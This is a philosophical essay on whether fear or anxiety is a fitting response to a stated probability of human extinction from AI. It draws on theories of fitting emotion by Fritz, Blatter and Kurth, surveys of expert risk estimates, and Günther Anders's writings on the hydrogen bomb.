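# Fear of Human Extinction from AI: Whether It Is Appropriate, and What Emotion Should Do in Judging the Risk

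## What it means to ask whether one should fear extinction

The fear of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the fear that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone. Both the philosophy of emotion, which studies when feelings are appropriate, and the psychology of risk bear on whether anyone ought to feel it. The question has also become practical, because many people who work on AI now think there is a sizeable probability of extinction, and not all of them appear to be afraid.

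The puzzle goes like this. A person says that there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone. She means it, and she feels nothing. She books her holidays and pays into her pension. Her number is a real one: Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, has put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). There is some testimony to the calm as well. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), whose academic author had recently attended an AI safety event, mentions researchers who expect AI to surpass people at every cognitive task soon but who "seem to live their lives as before". (That remark concerns being overtaken, which is a long way from being killed, and a person's outward routine reveals little about what she feels at three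 in the morning.)

Many people will sense that something is wrong with the calm person but may disagree about what. Perhaps she has made a mistake about the world, like someone who smells gas and doesn't mind. Her calm may be a moral failing, a coldness towards everyone who would die. It may be bad for her, if fear would have pushed her to protect herself. Or it may be harmless, because she can act on her estimate of the risk without fear, which would only have made her lose sleep. Each verdict needs its own argument, since an argument for one may have no bearing on the others.

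### When an emotion fits

*Affect* is feeling in the broad sense, from a faint impression that something is good or bad to a full emotion. Fear is the emotion people have towards what they take to be dangerous. The calm person believes that AI is dangerous but lacks *visceral fear*, which she would feel in her body and which would move her to act.

Blatter (2025), in *A Paradox of Past-Directed Fear*, defines danger as a probability, greater than zero and less than one, of harm to something valued. At other probabilities, different emotions are appropriate. If the harm is practically impossible, a person can feel reassured. If it has already happened, it is a loss, and sadness suits it better. For future harm that is certain, Blatter suggests dread, terror or despair, though he allows that this case is more controversial. On this account, it is appropriate to fear a one in ten chance of extinction,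 but dread would be more fitting if extinction were certain.

Anxiety is similar to fear. Fritz, in *Fitting Anxiety and Prudent Anxiety*, uses the word broadly, to include worry and apprehension, without implying that the anxious person is unwell. On the simple account he starts from, anxiety is the right response to any bad outcome that a person's evidence leaves uncertain. If extinction has a one-in-ten chance, it meets that condition as easily as it meets Blatter's condition for fear, so for this outcome it matters little which word we use.

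Both accounts follow a pattern that philosophers apply to emotions generally. Each emotion typically responds to an evaluative property: danger for fear, the loss of someone or something valuable for grief, wrongful or offensive behaviour for anger. The emotion is *fitting* when its object has that property. Fritz gives the example of a man who feels envious when he hears that his rival has won a promotion. He then learns that the news was false, but some of the envy lingers. The lingering envy is out of place in a way that the earlier envy was not, regardless of whether envy was ever useful or admirable.

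The envy case also shows that "fitting" is ambiguous, since it can mean matching the world or matching the evidence. Blatter calls an emotion "fitting" when it matches the world and *warranted* when the person has good reason to think that it fits. If someone falsely believes, through no fault of her own, that she has won the lottery, her joy is warranted but not fitting. Fritz uses "fitting" for a match with the evidence. This usage is more practical for extinction, because nobody can now compare the fear with the outcome, and nobody will be left to do so if extinction happens.

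An emotion can fit its object and still be unwise to have. In Fritz's example, a billionaire offers someone a thousand dollars to feel no amusement at a very funny joke. She would lose the money by being amused, but the joke is as funny as before. Philosophers call an emotion *prudent* when it is good for the person who has it, so her amusement would be fitting but imprudent. They call the bribe a *reason of the wrong kind* because it counts against being amused but has no bearing on whether the joke is funny. Fritz notes that some philosophers go further and deny that such a consideration is a reason for or against the emotion at all.

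Moral considerations can mislead in the same way. Someone might conclude that a cruel joke isn't funny because it may be wrong to laugh at it. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call this inference the moralistic fallacy, as *Against the Moralistic Fallacy* (2012) explains. Usefulness is different again, because an emotion can help a cause while harming the person who feels it. For example, fear may help a campaigner lobby well but make them sleep badly.

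The same distinctions apply to AI. "I couldn't do my job if I were afraid" concerns prudence, or perhaps usefulness. "Governments won't act until the public is frightened" concerns usefulness. Either might be an excellent reason to calm people down or to stir them up, but neither is evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Someone who concludes that there is nothing to fear because fear would ruin their life makes the same mistake as someone who takes the billionaire's money and then decides that the joke was poor.

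Even if fear of extinction is fitting, a calm person is mistaken to lack it only if fittingness requires an emotion rather than just permitting it. Patridge and Jordan (2017), writing about humour, treat reasons for amusement as "non-compelling", which suggests that someone can fail to laugh at a funny joke without making a mistake. They also observe that people criticise those who laugh too little as bores, so a general lack of amusement may be a fault even if failing to laugh at one joke is not. Fritz takes fittingness to be a requirement, and argues on that basis that almost everyone feels far less anxiety than would be fitting.

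Whether a person should fear extinction depends largely on whether fear is more like amusement or belief. A person who doesn't laugh at a good joke hasn't made a mistake, but someone who sees conclusive evidence and forms no belief has failed to respond as she should. The calm person is hard to fit into this comparison because she already has the belief. If her calm is a mistake about the world, the mistake must be in how she absorbs her probability estimate, not in the estimate itself. She may not grasp how bad extinction would be, for example, or her gut (what she immediately feels will happen) may not match her head (the view she reaches by explicit reasoning).

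### Whose loss it would be

In the doctoral thesis *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin offers an alternative to the view that emotions either match the world or fail to. Pál-Wallin argues that people express their cares and commitments through emotions, and that whether an emotion fits is relative to the particular person who has it. On a view like this, the first thing to ask the calm person is what she cares about. Blatter's definition of danger raises the same question more directly, since it requires harm to something *valued*.

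A person may fear extinction out of personal or impersonal concern. *Personal concern* is concern for oneself and the particular people one is attached to. *Impersonal concern* is concern for humanity, for future people in general, or for what is valuable, whoever is affected. If the calm person otherwise expects to live through the coming decade, a one in ten chance that everyone dies within it is also a one in ten chance that she and her children die. She can find that alarming even if she has no interest in humanity. Someone with impersonal concern would also be concerned for everyone else. More than eight billion people are alive, so a one in ten chance of extinction means more than 800 million expected deaths, and that figure leaves out the people who would otherwise have been born later.

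The date matters. A woman of seventy who gives the same probability for the whole period up to 2100 has little to fear for herself. She may have a good deal to fear for her grandchildren, and from an impersonal standpoint the later date hardly reduces the loss. To judge whether a person's fear is in proportion to the danger, one therefore has to specify who is in danger and by when.

### Extinction and its probability

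A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim, which Blatter describes as a degree of belief or confidence that something will happen or is already the case. Someone whose credence in extinction is 10% thinks AI probably will not kill everyone. This may partly explain why she is calm, but it doesn't show that her calm is fitting, because fear responds to the danger of an outcome and does not require believing that the outcome will occur. Most patients who are told they have a one in ten chance of dying in surgery are frightened, even though they expect to survive.

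Literal extinction means that no human being survives. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers this the likely result of building superhuman AI with current methods, describes it as "literally everyone on the planet dying" in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Surveys often ask about something wider. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) takes its wording from one of the largest surveys of AI researchers: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". People could live through disempowerment, perhaps for a long time, so fearing for one's life is different from fearing for human self-government. The probability a person gives to "extinction or disempowerment" is also only an upper limit on the probability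 they give to extinction, which may be much lower.

Published estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty. AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asked the wider question in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. A quarter of the respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to figures quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, but for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, a much lower threshold than extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) records that,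 as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 at 5% on average, with about three percentage points of that from AI. Individual estimates vary more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at under 0.01%. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors answered between 60% and 80%, others called the risk low, and others said too little is known to give a figure, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

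These figures are less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, as Portfolio notes. Experts in machine learning haven't necessarily thought much about the risk, either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the field, said 10% within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but in the same interview he said nobody knows how to estimate the risk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a more basic objection, quoted by Scripps News. She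 says a scientific claim must be one that somebody could prove or disprove, and she doesn't think the predictions of doom meet that standard.

Someone who accepts Khlaaf's complaint will reject the calm person's probability estimate, and may be right to. But that doesn't settle what a person with a given credence in extinction should feel, or what she should do with the feeling. LeCun's calm isn't puzzling in this way. If the chance really is below one in ten thousand, there is very little to fear, and anyone who wants to unsettle him has to argue about AI rather than emotion. The puzzle arises for people who give a high probability but feel little, and also for people who are terrified but give a tiny probability or have no estimate.

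People who have thought about the conditional question tend toward one of four answers. Some hold that people ought to feel fear, so that a person who believes in the danger and does not feel it falls short in accuracy or in duty. Others hold that fear is a poor guide to how likely or how large a harm is, and that calculation should replace it. A third group disagrees with the second, holding that people perceive through emotion values that calculation misses. A fourth holds that people are obliged to act, not to feel, so a calm person is not at fault as long as she does what a one in ten chance calls for. A person can accept parts of several answers. She can think that her fear is fitting and still want a regulator to work from numbers. It is harder to hold both that calculation should replace fear and that fear is how people come to understand what would be lost in extinction.

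## An unwanted lottery and the failure to worry

Fritz argues that, by the standard of fit, people ought to feel anxious about the dangers they believe in, though he also thinks that anyone who met this standard would be miserable. He writes about anxiety in general and never mentions AI, so readers have to work out what his view implies about extinction.

Fritz's main example is a game he calls Terrible Lottery. Somebody has entered a woman in a draw against her will, with her name on one slip and 999 others left blank. If her slip comes out, she must give away her most prized possessions and spend three months in solitary confinement; otherwise nothing happens to anyone. Her chance of losing is only 0.1%, but Fritz thinks that if anxiety ever fits anything, it fits this. He thinks some anxiety would still fit if there were 99,999 blanks, and he invites anyone who disagrees to imagine a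 nastier punishment.

He explains such cases with the Simple View, the account of anxiety he starts from. It requires only that the outcome be bad and that the person's evidence leave it unsettled.

Fritz then needs two premises. The first is that, for almost everyone, anxiety is a fitting response to an enormous range of possible outcomes, such as cancer, a new war within the year, or losing their job in a recession. The second is that fittingness is demanding, meaning that people are required to feel a fitting emotion and not merely permitted to. A tax law is demanding because people break it by not filing a return, while a restaurant's rule that customers may smoke on the patio is permissive because nobody breaks it by not smoking. If both premises are true, almost everyone violates the norms of fitting emotion almost all the time by not worrying.

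### Extinction in place of confinement

Now suppose the marked slip brings human extinction. A woman whose credence in extinction is 0.1% faces the same odds as in Terrible Lottery, but a far worse outcome. If her credence is 10%, she is a hundred times as likely to lose. If it is one in five million, she is 5,000 times less likely to lose than in Terrible Lottery, and fifty times less likely than in the version with 100,000 slips.

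Comparing the odds isn't enough, because the outcomes differ so much. For personal concern, time lost is a crude measure of badness. The woman is assumed to have another forty years to live otherwise, and the three months of confinement are counted as entirely lost, ignoring the possessions. For impersonal concern, one can count expected deaths in a world of eight billion people.

| Outcome | Chance | Expected loss of her own time | Expected deaths |
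|---|---|---|---|
| Confinement, 1,000 slips | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 hours | none |
| Confinement, 100,000 slips | 1 in 100,000 | just over 1 minute | none |
| Extinction | 10% | 4 years | 800 million |
| Extinction | 0.1% | about 2 weeks | 8 million |
| Extinction | 1 in 5 million | about 4 minutes | 1,600 |

By this measure, even the smallest chance of extinction in the table is worse for the woman than the lottery with 100,000 slips. If some anxiety about that lottery is appropriate, it is hard to see why some anxiety about a one in five million chance of extinction would not be, even for someone who cares only about herself.

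Many people will find this hard to accept, but there may be a way to avoid it. Fritz leaves open what it takes for evidence to settle a question. On one reading, any probability between zero and one leaves the question unsettled. On another, a question is unsettled only if a rational person would suspend judgement about it instead of believing one answer outright. According to several theories he cites, lottery players should suspend judgement about whether their tickets will lose, and according to one of them, this is because statistics alone do not justify believing that a particular ticket will lose. But Fritz thinks he can rationally believe that Bigfoot will not murder him tonight, so on the second reading he has nothing to be anxious about.

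Nobody can work out a one-in-five-million chance of extinction by counting slips of paper, as they could in a lottery. Someone who gives that figure may mean only that she finds extinction far-fetched. If so, she has dismissed it as most people dismiss Bigfoot, and her calm is not a failing. She could give the same explanation for a figure of 0.1%, since people hold many ordinary beliefs with slightly less than complete confidence. At 10% that explanation is implausible, because someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone still treats the question as open. Anxiety is then fitting on either reading.

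### How strong the fear should be

The argument so far shows only that some anxiety is fitting. The calm person could reply that she does feel slightly uneasy when the subject comes up, and ask how much more anxious she should be. Fritz borrows a distinction from D'Arms and Jacobson between an emotion's *shape* and its *size*. An emotion has the wrong shape if it is the wrong kind of response, like fear of a harmless spider. It has the wrong size if it is too strong or too weak, like manic glee at finding a lollipop.

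As a rough guide, how much fear is appropriate seems to depend on the probability of the harm multiplied by how bad it would be. Muir and Greenberg (2020) suggest that an anxious person can estimate the expected value of her situation to check whether her response is proportionate. She should be more afraid of the worse of two equally likely outcomes, and of the more likely of two equally bad ones.

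This rule is inexact in at least two ways. The product of probability and badness is highest when the harm is certain, but on the Simple View the fitting response is then something more like dread than anxiety. Timing also matters. In a variant of a case that Fritz calls High-Stakes Surgery, a surgeon has finished operating on someone's loved one, who is now equally likely to be well or irreparably harmed. Nobody can change the result. The person waiting hears about the surgery at 8 a.m. and will learn the result just after midnight. Fritz thinks it is fitting for her to be more anxious at midnight than at noon, although neither the odds nor the stakes have changed. It might therefore be fitting for a person who expects AI to become dangerous within three years to feel more fear than someone who gives the same probability for the end of the century, even if both would lose equally much.

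There may also be no single correct amount of fear. Fritz argues in *Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* that people sometimes have leeway in how strongly to feel a fitting emotion. If a fan's admiration for an athlete is fitting, for example, very slightly more admiration would have been fitting too. Fear of extinction may also have a range of fitting strengths. That would help someone who is moderately afraid and wonders whether she should be terrified, but it would be much less help to someone who feels nothing.

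A harder problem is that the fitting amount of anxiety may be more than anyone can feel. In the table, the woman loses 16,000 times as much expected time from a 10% chance of extinction as from Terrible Lottery. She can't feel 16,000 times as much anxiety, and the fitting amount is even larger if we count the other people who would die.

Fritz accepts that norms of fit can be impossible to meet. He compares them with the standard of perfectly coherent credences, or with a sculptor's aim of making an exact likeness, which can be real standards even though everyone falls short of them. On this view, the terrified person also falls short, and the calm person falls further short. It would be odd to single her out as the one with the defective emotions.

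He also leaves room for a gentler standard. Fritz (2023), in *Unfitting Absent Emotion*, allows that what fits may vary with people's emotional sensibilities and capacities, so that two people in the same situation could fittingly respond very differently. A woman who has never felt more than mild apprehension about anything might then meet her own standard with mild apprehension about extinction. But this is no use to someone who lies awake before a job interview and feels nothing about a one in ten chance that she and everyone she knows will die. She clearly has the capacity. Her feelings are in the wrong order, and one can see that without knowing how many units of fear extinction deserves. (Whether anybody's feelings stay in the right order when the number of victims grows is a question for experiments.)

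### Why feeling nothing might be allowed

A person with a credence of 10% can still reject the second premise and hold that fear of extinction, like laughter at a good joke, is fitting but optional.

The *argument from excess* supports her. The world contains far more to respond to than anyone can manage. Fritz describes a driver who, in a few seconds, hears about an unjust policy from a newsreader with a funny voice, notices the lovely weather and passes a dead animal on the road. Indignation, amusement, delight and disgust would all be fitting, and he will probably miss some of them. It seems harsh to call this a failure. Similarly, Mark Nelson holds that nobody violates a duty merely by not forming a belief that their evidence supports, and Daniel Whiting holds that nobody goes wrong merely by failing to respond to a beautiful thing.

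Even a permissive view has to forbid some emotions, or it would allow glee at a friend's injury. Its defenders therefore say that a person can go wrong by having the wrong emotion, but never by having none. Fritz thinks this position is unstable. He imagines learning that there is a significant chance of a massive ecological disaster and feeling only the twinge he gets when his niece looks likely to stub her toe. That twinge is clearly too weak. Yet if he felt nothing at all, the permissive view would accept his response, because there would be no emotion to criticise. It is hard to see how feeling nothing could be acceptable when feeling too little is not.

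Fritz defends this point with an analogy to belief. Suppose someone's evidence supports a credence of 80%, and a rule says that lower credences are increasingly irrational, except that a credence of zero is perfectly fine. Nobody would accept this rule, and he argues that "no emotion, no problem" has the same structure.

Nearly everyone agrees that fear can be too strong, so anyone who resists the argument by denying that it can be too weak has to explain the difference. Intense fear is unpleasant and unhealthy in a way that weak fear isn't, but those are prudential reasons to avoid it and don't affect whether the fear fits the danger. The argument applies almost unchanged to extinction, since a massive ecological disaster is already close to it. It implies that staying calm about a 10% chance of extinction is a failing.

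The calm person might defend herself by distinguishing *apathy* from *mere emotionlessness*, since Fritz grants that some absences of feeling can't be unfitting. If apathy requires having paid attention to something, she is apathetic, because she has thought about extinction for long enough to put a number on it. Her defence is stronger if apathy means regarding something as unimportant, because she sincerely says extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened. Fritz replies with the case of a man who hears that a hurricane is about to destroy his home town, probably killing many of his family and friends, and who feels only a flicker of fear. He may just be worn out, and he need not have judged the hurricane to be a minor matter, but his fear is still too weak. By the same reasoning, the calm person's sincere judgement doesn't make her calm fitting.

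I think the reply succeeds, though it makes the failing a rather thin one.

The exhausted man has no false belief about the hurricane, and he loves his family. If calm about extinction is unfitting in the same way, a person can feel it without having misjudged the danger or being cold.

*Why Fittingness Is Only Sometimes Demand-Like* is more lenient about small matters. Fritz argues that someone at a yard sale who gets no pleasure from a cupboard's rather beautiful door hasn't gone wrong, and neither has someone who doesn't worry about mildly worrying news from the stock market. But fear of a raging wildfire near one's home is more than an acceptable option. Fritz explains the difference by arguing that apathy can also be fitting or unfitting. A person may feel either fear or apathy when both fit, but when only fear fits, its absence is a failure. A 10% chance of extinction is surely like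 the wildfire, though a one-in-five-million chance might be like the stock market news, at least for someone thinking only of herself.

In *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, Berker (2022) treats fittingness as a separate category rather than a kind of requirement or permission. That would undermine the wording of the second premise but not the worry behind it, because one can still ask whether feeling nothing is unfitting. The twinge argument applies equally to that question.

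Being preoccupied is a more sympathetic excuse. In another of Fritz's cases, a man called Reza hears a joke just after learning that a beloved relative has died, and he is barely amused. One might say that amusement would only clutter his mind. Fritz rejects this general approach, partly because it implies that an unusually sensitive person who managed to respond to everything would be at fault. Even if he is wrong about that, the excuse suits jokes better than extinction. Someone planning a holiday is preoccupied with something less important than extinction. A woman nursing a dying parent has a better excuse, although on Fritz's view her lack of fear would still be unfitting, even if she were blameless.

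### Narrower conditions for fitting anxiety

Other philosophers have proposed conditions that would reduce the number of things people ought to be anxious about. These conditions have different implications for anxiety about extinction.

One proposal is that only sufficiently bad outcomes call for anxiety. Fritz points out that the threshold must also depend on probability, because endless catastrophes have some minute chance of happening. He then argues that the threshold must be low. In his case Dangerous Toy, a man watches a child play with a toy that has a 5% chance of slipping and permanently blinding the child in one eye, and an unbreakable transparent barrier prevents him from helping. If he watches intently and stays perfectly calm, something seems to be missing from his response. So a 5% chance of a serious injury to one child is above the threshold.

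Extinction at 10% is twice as likely as the injury in Dangerous Toy and would kill every child, so this proposal implies that staying calm about it is a failing. At 0.1%, extinction is fifty times less likely than the injury, but death is much worse than losing an eye, and billions of people would die. At one in five million, it is 250,000 times less likely. Someone who counts only her own death can reasonably say that this risk falls below the threshold, which would excuse her calm. It probably doesn't if she counts everyone's, since 1,600 expected deaths are worse than a 5% risk to one eye.

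A second proposal limits the demand to what a person is paying attention to. This would excuse the calm person for most of her day, when she is thinking about something else, such as booking a flight. Her calm would be a failing only while she discusses the probability of extinction. Fritz worries that the proposal rewards wilful ignorance, since a self-centred man could escape the demand to be distressed by racial injustice just by never thinking about it. Still, some version of the proposal seems right for ordinary life, because a man who loves his children is not failing them during the hours when he isn't imagining their deaths.

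Some people were once frightened and have got used to the idea. Oded Na'aman has argued that grief can fittingly fade with time although the loss stays the same. The midnight wait in High-Stakes Surgery suggests that anxiety is different, because there it fittingly grows as the answer comes nearer. If a researcher thinks that dangerous AI is closer than it was three years ago, the passage of time gives her reason to be more afraid, and she would need some other defence for having got used to it.

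### Kurth's condition

Charlie Kurth's account offers more to people who feel they can do nothing. Kurth takes anxiety to be a response to "problematic uncertainty", meaning a lack of information about a possible threat or challenge. In *Apprehending anxiety*, Vazard and Kurth (2022) write that anxiety makes people vigilant and inclines them to assess and reduce a risk. They think well-calibrated anxiety can underlie caution, which they regard as a virtue.

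This is close to the Simple View, but Kurth (2018), in *The Anxious Mind*, adds a condition. As Fritz reports Kurth's view, anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to assess the threat further and to take steps to reduce her exposure to it. If the function of anxiety is to make people investigate and take precautions, it seems misplaced when there is nothing to investigate and no precaution to take.

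Whether it is a mistake to be calm about extinction then depends on who is calm. An AI safety researcher has reason to find out more about the threat and to reduce it, because that is her job. If fittingness is demanding, her calm is a failing on Kurth's account, and calm in people like her was what seemed puzzling in the first place. A retired bus driver with no influence over AI companies may have no such reason, in which case his calm is not a mistake. But he would need to be quite sure that he can't help, since he can read about the risk, vote and write to his representative, and a very small contribution to preventing eight billion deaths might be reason enough.

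Fritz objects that anxiety is obviously fitting in High-Stakes Surgery and Dangerous Toy, even though nothing can be done in either case. He also suspects that Kurth's condition relies on a reason of the wrong kind, namely whether anxiety would be useful. Extinction makes the objection more vivid. Suppose that a woman's last chance to help prevent it passed yesterday, and that the probability is still 10%. On Kurth's condition, her fear stopped being fitting when that chance passed. She might well stop working on the problem, but it would be bizarre to tell her that she no longer had anything to be anxious about.

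Kurth could reply that the relative in the waiting room has reason to find out more, even if she can't act on it for five minutes. Blatter notices something similar about fear of what has already happened, which pushes people to find out more because they can no longer protect anyone. A reason to find out more would satisfy the first half of Kurth's condition, but the second half requires a reason to reduce one's exposure, and the relative has none. The condition is plausible as a description of when anxiety is useful, but it seems too narrow as a condition on when anxiety is fitting, and the bus driver should not rely on it.

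### Blatter and the evidence for fear

Fear can seem reasonable even when the outcome is already settled. Blatter, writing about a different problem, describes an investor whose broker rings to say that the stock market has crashed, and then the phone dies. The investor panics. His money is already either lost or safe, so there is no longer a real chance of harm, yet his fear seems perfectly reasonable. If fear required a real chance of harm, he could work out that his fear was unjustified without learning what had happened to his money. This gives a reason to reject the argument, sometimes made by calm people, that there is no point in fearing extinction because it will either happen or it won't.

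Blatter concludes that a person's fear is warranted if her evidence rationally justifies a credence strictly between zero and one that something will harm, or has harmed, what she values. The investor's fear meets this condition. So would fear of extinction in a world where physics had already fixed the outcome, if the person didn't know what it was.

Blatter then defines fear as fitting if it would still be warranted for a person with ideal information. The theorist decides what counts as ideal. If it includes everything a person could reasonably find out, her fear of extinction fits as long as she would keep her credence in it after doing the research. Someone's terror after reading one headline may be warranted, but it does not fit if she would lose nearly all of her credence after a month's reading. If ideal information includes the future, no fear of a future event fits, because a fully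 informed person would know how things turn out. Blatter thinks a more moderate standard is enough.

Fear is warranted at a credence of 10% or 0.1% if the evidence justifies that credence, which sceptics about such estimates will dispute. It is less clear whether fear is warranted at one in five million. That probability is greater than zero, which is all the definition requires, but Blatter also says that fear does not fit a harm that is "as good as impossible", and many people would describe such odds that way.

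Blatter states when a person is entitled to be afraid but leaves open whether she is wrong not to be. Blatter's account can therefore be used to defend a frightened person against the charge of irrationality, but not to criticise a calm one at any of the three figures. That criticism also needs Fritz's second premise, which is compatible with Blatter's account.

### Fitting and imprudent

At 10%, then, the case that calm is unfitting is fairly strong, and the remaining excuses for it are inattention and an unusually placid temperament. But a calm person can still ask whether they should worry more, since Fritz himself argues that feeling all the anxiety that fits would be deeply imprudent.

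He starts by assuming that unpleasant feelings are bad for the person who has them, other things being equal. Anxiety can make up for this by prompting someone to check the stove, or to spread her investments when she fears a crash she can't prevent. But most of the bad things people know might happen have no bearing on any decision they face. It isn't prudent for someone watching hostage negotiations on television to worry just because she might conceivably think of the perfect words to end the siege.

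Anxiety might be good for a person even when it is useless, because it might be good to respond to the world as it really is. Fritz doubts that this benefit outweighs the unpleasantness. Someone who has finished a book about historical atrocities is usually better off distracting herself, if she can do so without forgetting what she has learned. She can still respond to reality by enjoying something that deserves enjoyment.

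Kurth believes that moral concern consists partly in feelings like anxiety, which would make anxiety part of being a good person. Fritz answers with a variation on the surgery case, in which somebody injects the waiting relative with a drug that temporarily removes all her anxiety. She is no less virtuous, because she cares about the patient as much as before. Kurth has replied that a person who lost anxiety altogether might be unable to care fully about others. That could be true, but it would not show that she needs to feel all the anxiety that is fitting.

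The drug case matters for extinction because it shows the difference between calm and indifference. A woman may care a great deal about humanity, and work hard on its behalf, without feeling afraid. A critic who accuses her of coldness would have to find it in her commitments and actions.

She can admit that her calm doesn't match her credence but defend it by saying that she is better off calm. Fritz doesn't say that she should be more afraid all things considered. He leaves open how to weigh fit against prudence, and mentions a view on which norms of fit have no real authority, so we should follow prudence whenever the two conflict. She can also point out that her critics are calm about thousands of things that merit anxiety.

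She can't conclude from this that there is nothing to fear, and she should be careful with the appeal to prudence, because Fritz shows only that it would be imprudent to feel *all* the anxiety that fits. Some of it may be worth having, especially for people who are well placed to make a difference. The bus driver probably does nothing wrong by not worrying about extinction. A researcher who could lower its probability has to ask whether some fear would make her more careful or just worse at her work, which depends on how fear affects people in her position.

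## The hydrogen bomb and the claim that people have a duty to be afraid

In the 1950s Günther Anders, a German philosopher who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued that people were far too little afraid of the hydrogen bomb and had a duty to become more afraid. He would not have accepted "I am better off calm" as a defence for not being afraid. The United States had first tested such a bomb in 1952, and within two years it exploded one about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Anders believed that humanity could now kill itself off, and he was struck by how few people seemed troubled by this.

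Anders made the argument at length in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956). That year the magazine *Dissent* published an English essay, *Reflections on the H Bomb*, which is a shortened chapter of the book, according to UC Santa Barbara's website on Anders. A shorter version, *Theses for the Atomic Age*, began as a handout for students at a two-day seminar he taught in Berlin in February 1959, who had asked him to leave them something to discuss. The English translation followed in 1962.

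### Why feeling fails as the harm grows

Anders begins with ordinary guilt and grief. A murderer can picture the man he killed and repent, and a widow can mourn her husband, but nobody can mourn a million people, or repent of killing them, in anything like the same way. In *Reflections* he writes that people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city out of existence, because a city full of dead people remains "a mere word" to them.

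Anders explains this by arguing that people's ability to make things has outgrown their ability to imagine and feel what those things do. He calls this the Promethean discrepancy, after the titan who stole fire for mankind. He also calls people with hydrogen bombs "inverted Utopians" because they can build something whose effects they can't imagine, while Utopians can imagine a perfect society but can't build it.

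Anders thinks that someone who is about to do harm normally pictures the result, recoils, and stops. If the result is too large to picture, he doesn't recoil, so nothing stops him. Psychologists call a stimulus subliminal when it is too weak for a person to notice. Anders thinks a stimulus can also be too big to produce a reaction, and in the *Theses* he calls this the "supraliminal". So the enormity of an act can make it easier to commit. Anders says it is incomparably easier to kill a hundred thousand people by pressing a button than to kill one person.

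Extinction is harder still to picture. When someone imagines the death of a person she loves, which is difficult enough, she imagines the familiar world with one person missing. To imagine extinction, she would have to remove the human world too, which leaves no background against which to picture anyone's absence.

Anders adds an organisational reason. Dropping the bomb takes physicists, engineers, clerks and officers, who each do a small part of the work and can do it conscientiously without seeing the whole. He thinks it is pointless to accuse them of having no conscience, because the division of labour means they never face anything their consciences could judge. An engineer who spends her days making one part of an AI system run faster is in much the same position.

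All this is based on observation and argument, not experiments. Psychologists have since tested whether feeling grows with the number of victims. Anders's best-known comparison would be a poor test of this, because it changes both the killer's distance from the victims and the number of dead. Pressing a button is easier than stabbing someone even if the button kills only one person, so the comparison can't show how much of the ease comes from the number of dead.

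### What a calm person's calm is worth as evidence

If Anders is right about the gap, calm is not evidence of safety, though many people treat their own lack of alarm that way. Suppose nine in ten people would stay calm if extinction were a serious danger, because they can't take it in, and nine in ten would also stay calm if there were no danger. Learning that someone is calm should then not change one's estimate of the danger.

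A person's failure to feel fear doesn't show that the danger is great. Anders takes the danger as established, and *Reflections* contains no estimate of how likely a nuclear war was. A reader in 1956 who thought nuclear war extremely unlikely could explain her calm by that belief, and had no reason to suspect her imagination. Anders's diagnosis of a defective imagination applies only to people who already believe in the danger, such as a woman who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and feels nothing.

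Anders also doesn't think that such a woman should take comfort from calm experts. In the *Theses* he sees no reason to suppose that the people in charge of the bomb can imagine its effects better than anyone else, and thinks it more likely that they have no inkling of what is at stake. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024), an essay that applies his ideas to climate change, reports that he regarded handing the question to specialists as proof of moral blindness. That goes too far, because a specialist may well know more about the probability of an accident, and it is sensible to use her estimate. But her composure is no reason for others to be calm, since knowing more about warheads doesn't help a person feel a million deaths.

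Anders also had a second explanation for the calm, which was that the idea of progress has made people blind to the apocalypse. *Transcendence of the Negative*, an article on his view of apocalypse, quotes the German passage in a note. People who assume that history keeps improving don't expect it to stop. Evidence could correct that mistaken expectation, but no amount of evidence will enlarge a person's capacity to feel a large loss. If someone sincerely gives extinction a one in ten chance and is still calm, only this limited capacity does much to explain it, unless she instinctively expects progress to continue even though she no longer believes it will.

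### The duty to become more afraid

Anders writes in *Reflections* that "we have good reason to think that our fear is by far too small". In his view, fear that matched the danger would paralyse people or keep them in constant alarm. He thought he was living in an age of inability to fear, and that calling it an age of anxiety, as commentators at the time liked to do, helped those who wanted the public to stay unafraid. He wanted people to have "the courage to be frightened, and to frighten others, too", as The Brooklyn Rail quotes him in English.

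The *Theses* describe the kind of fear he had in mind. People who feel it don't mind being called cowards, and it sends them into the streets rather than under the bed. It is also a loving fear, felt for everyone alive and for future generations as well as for oneself.

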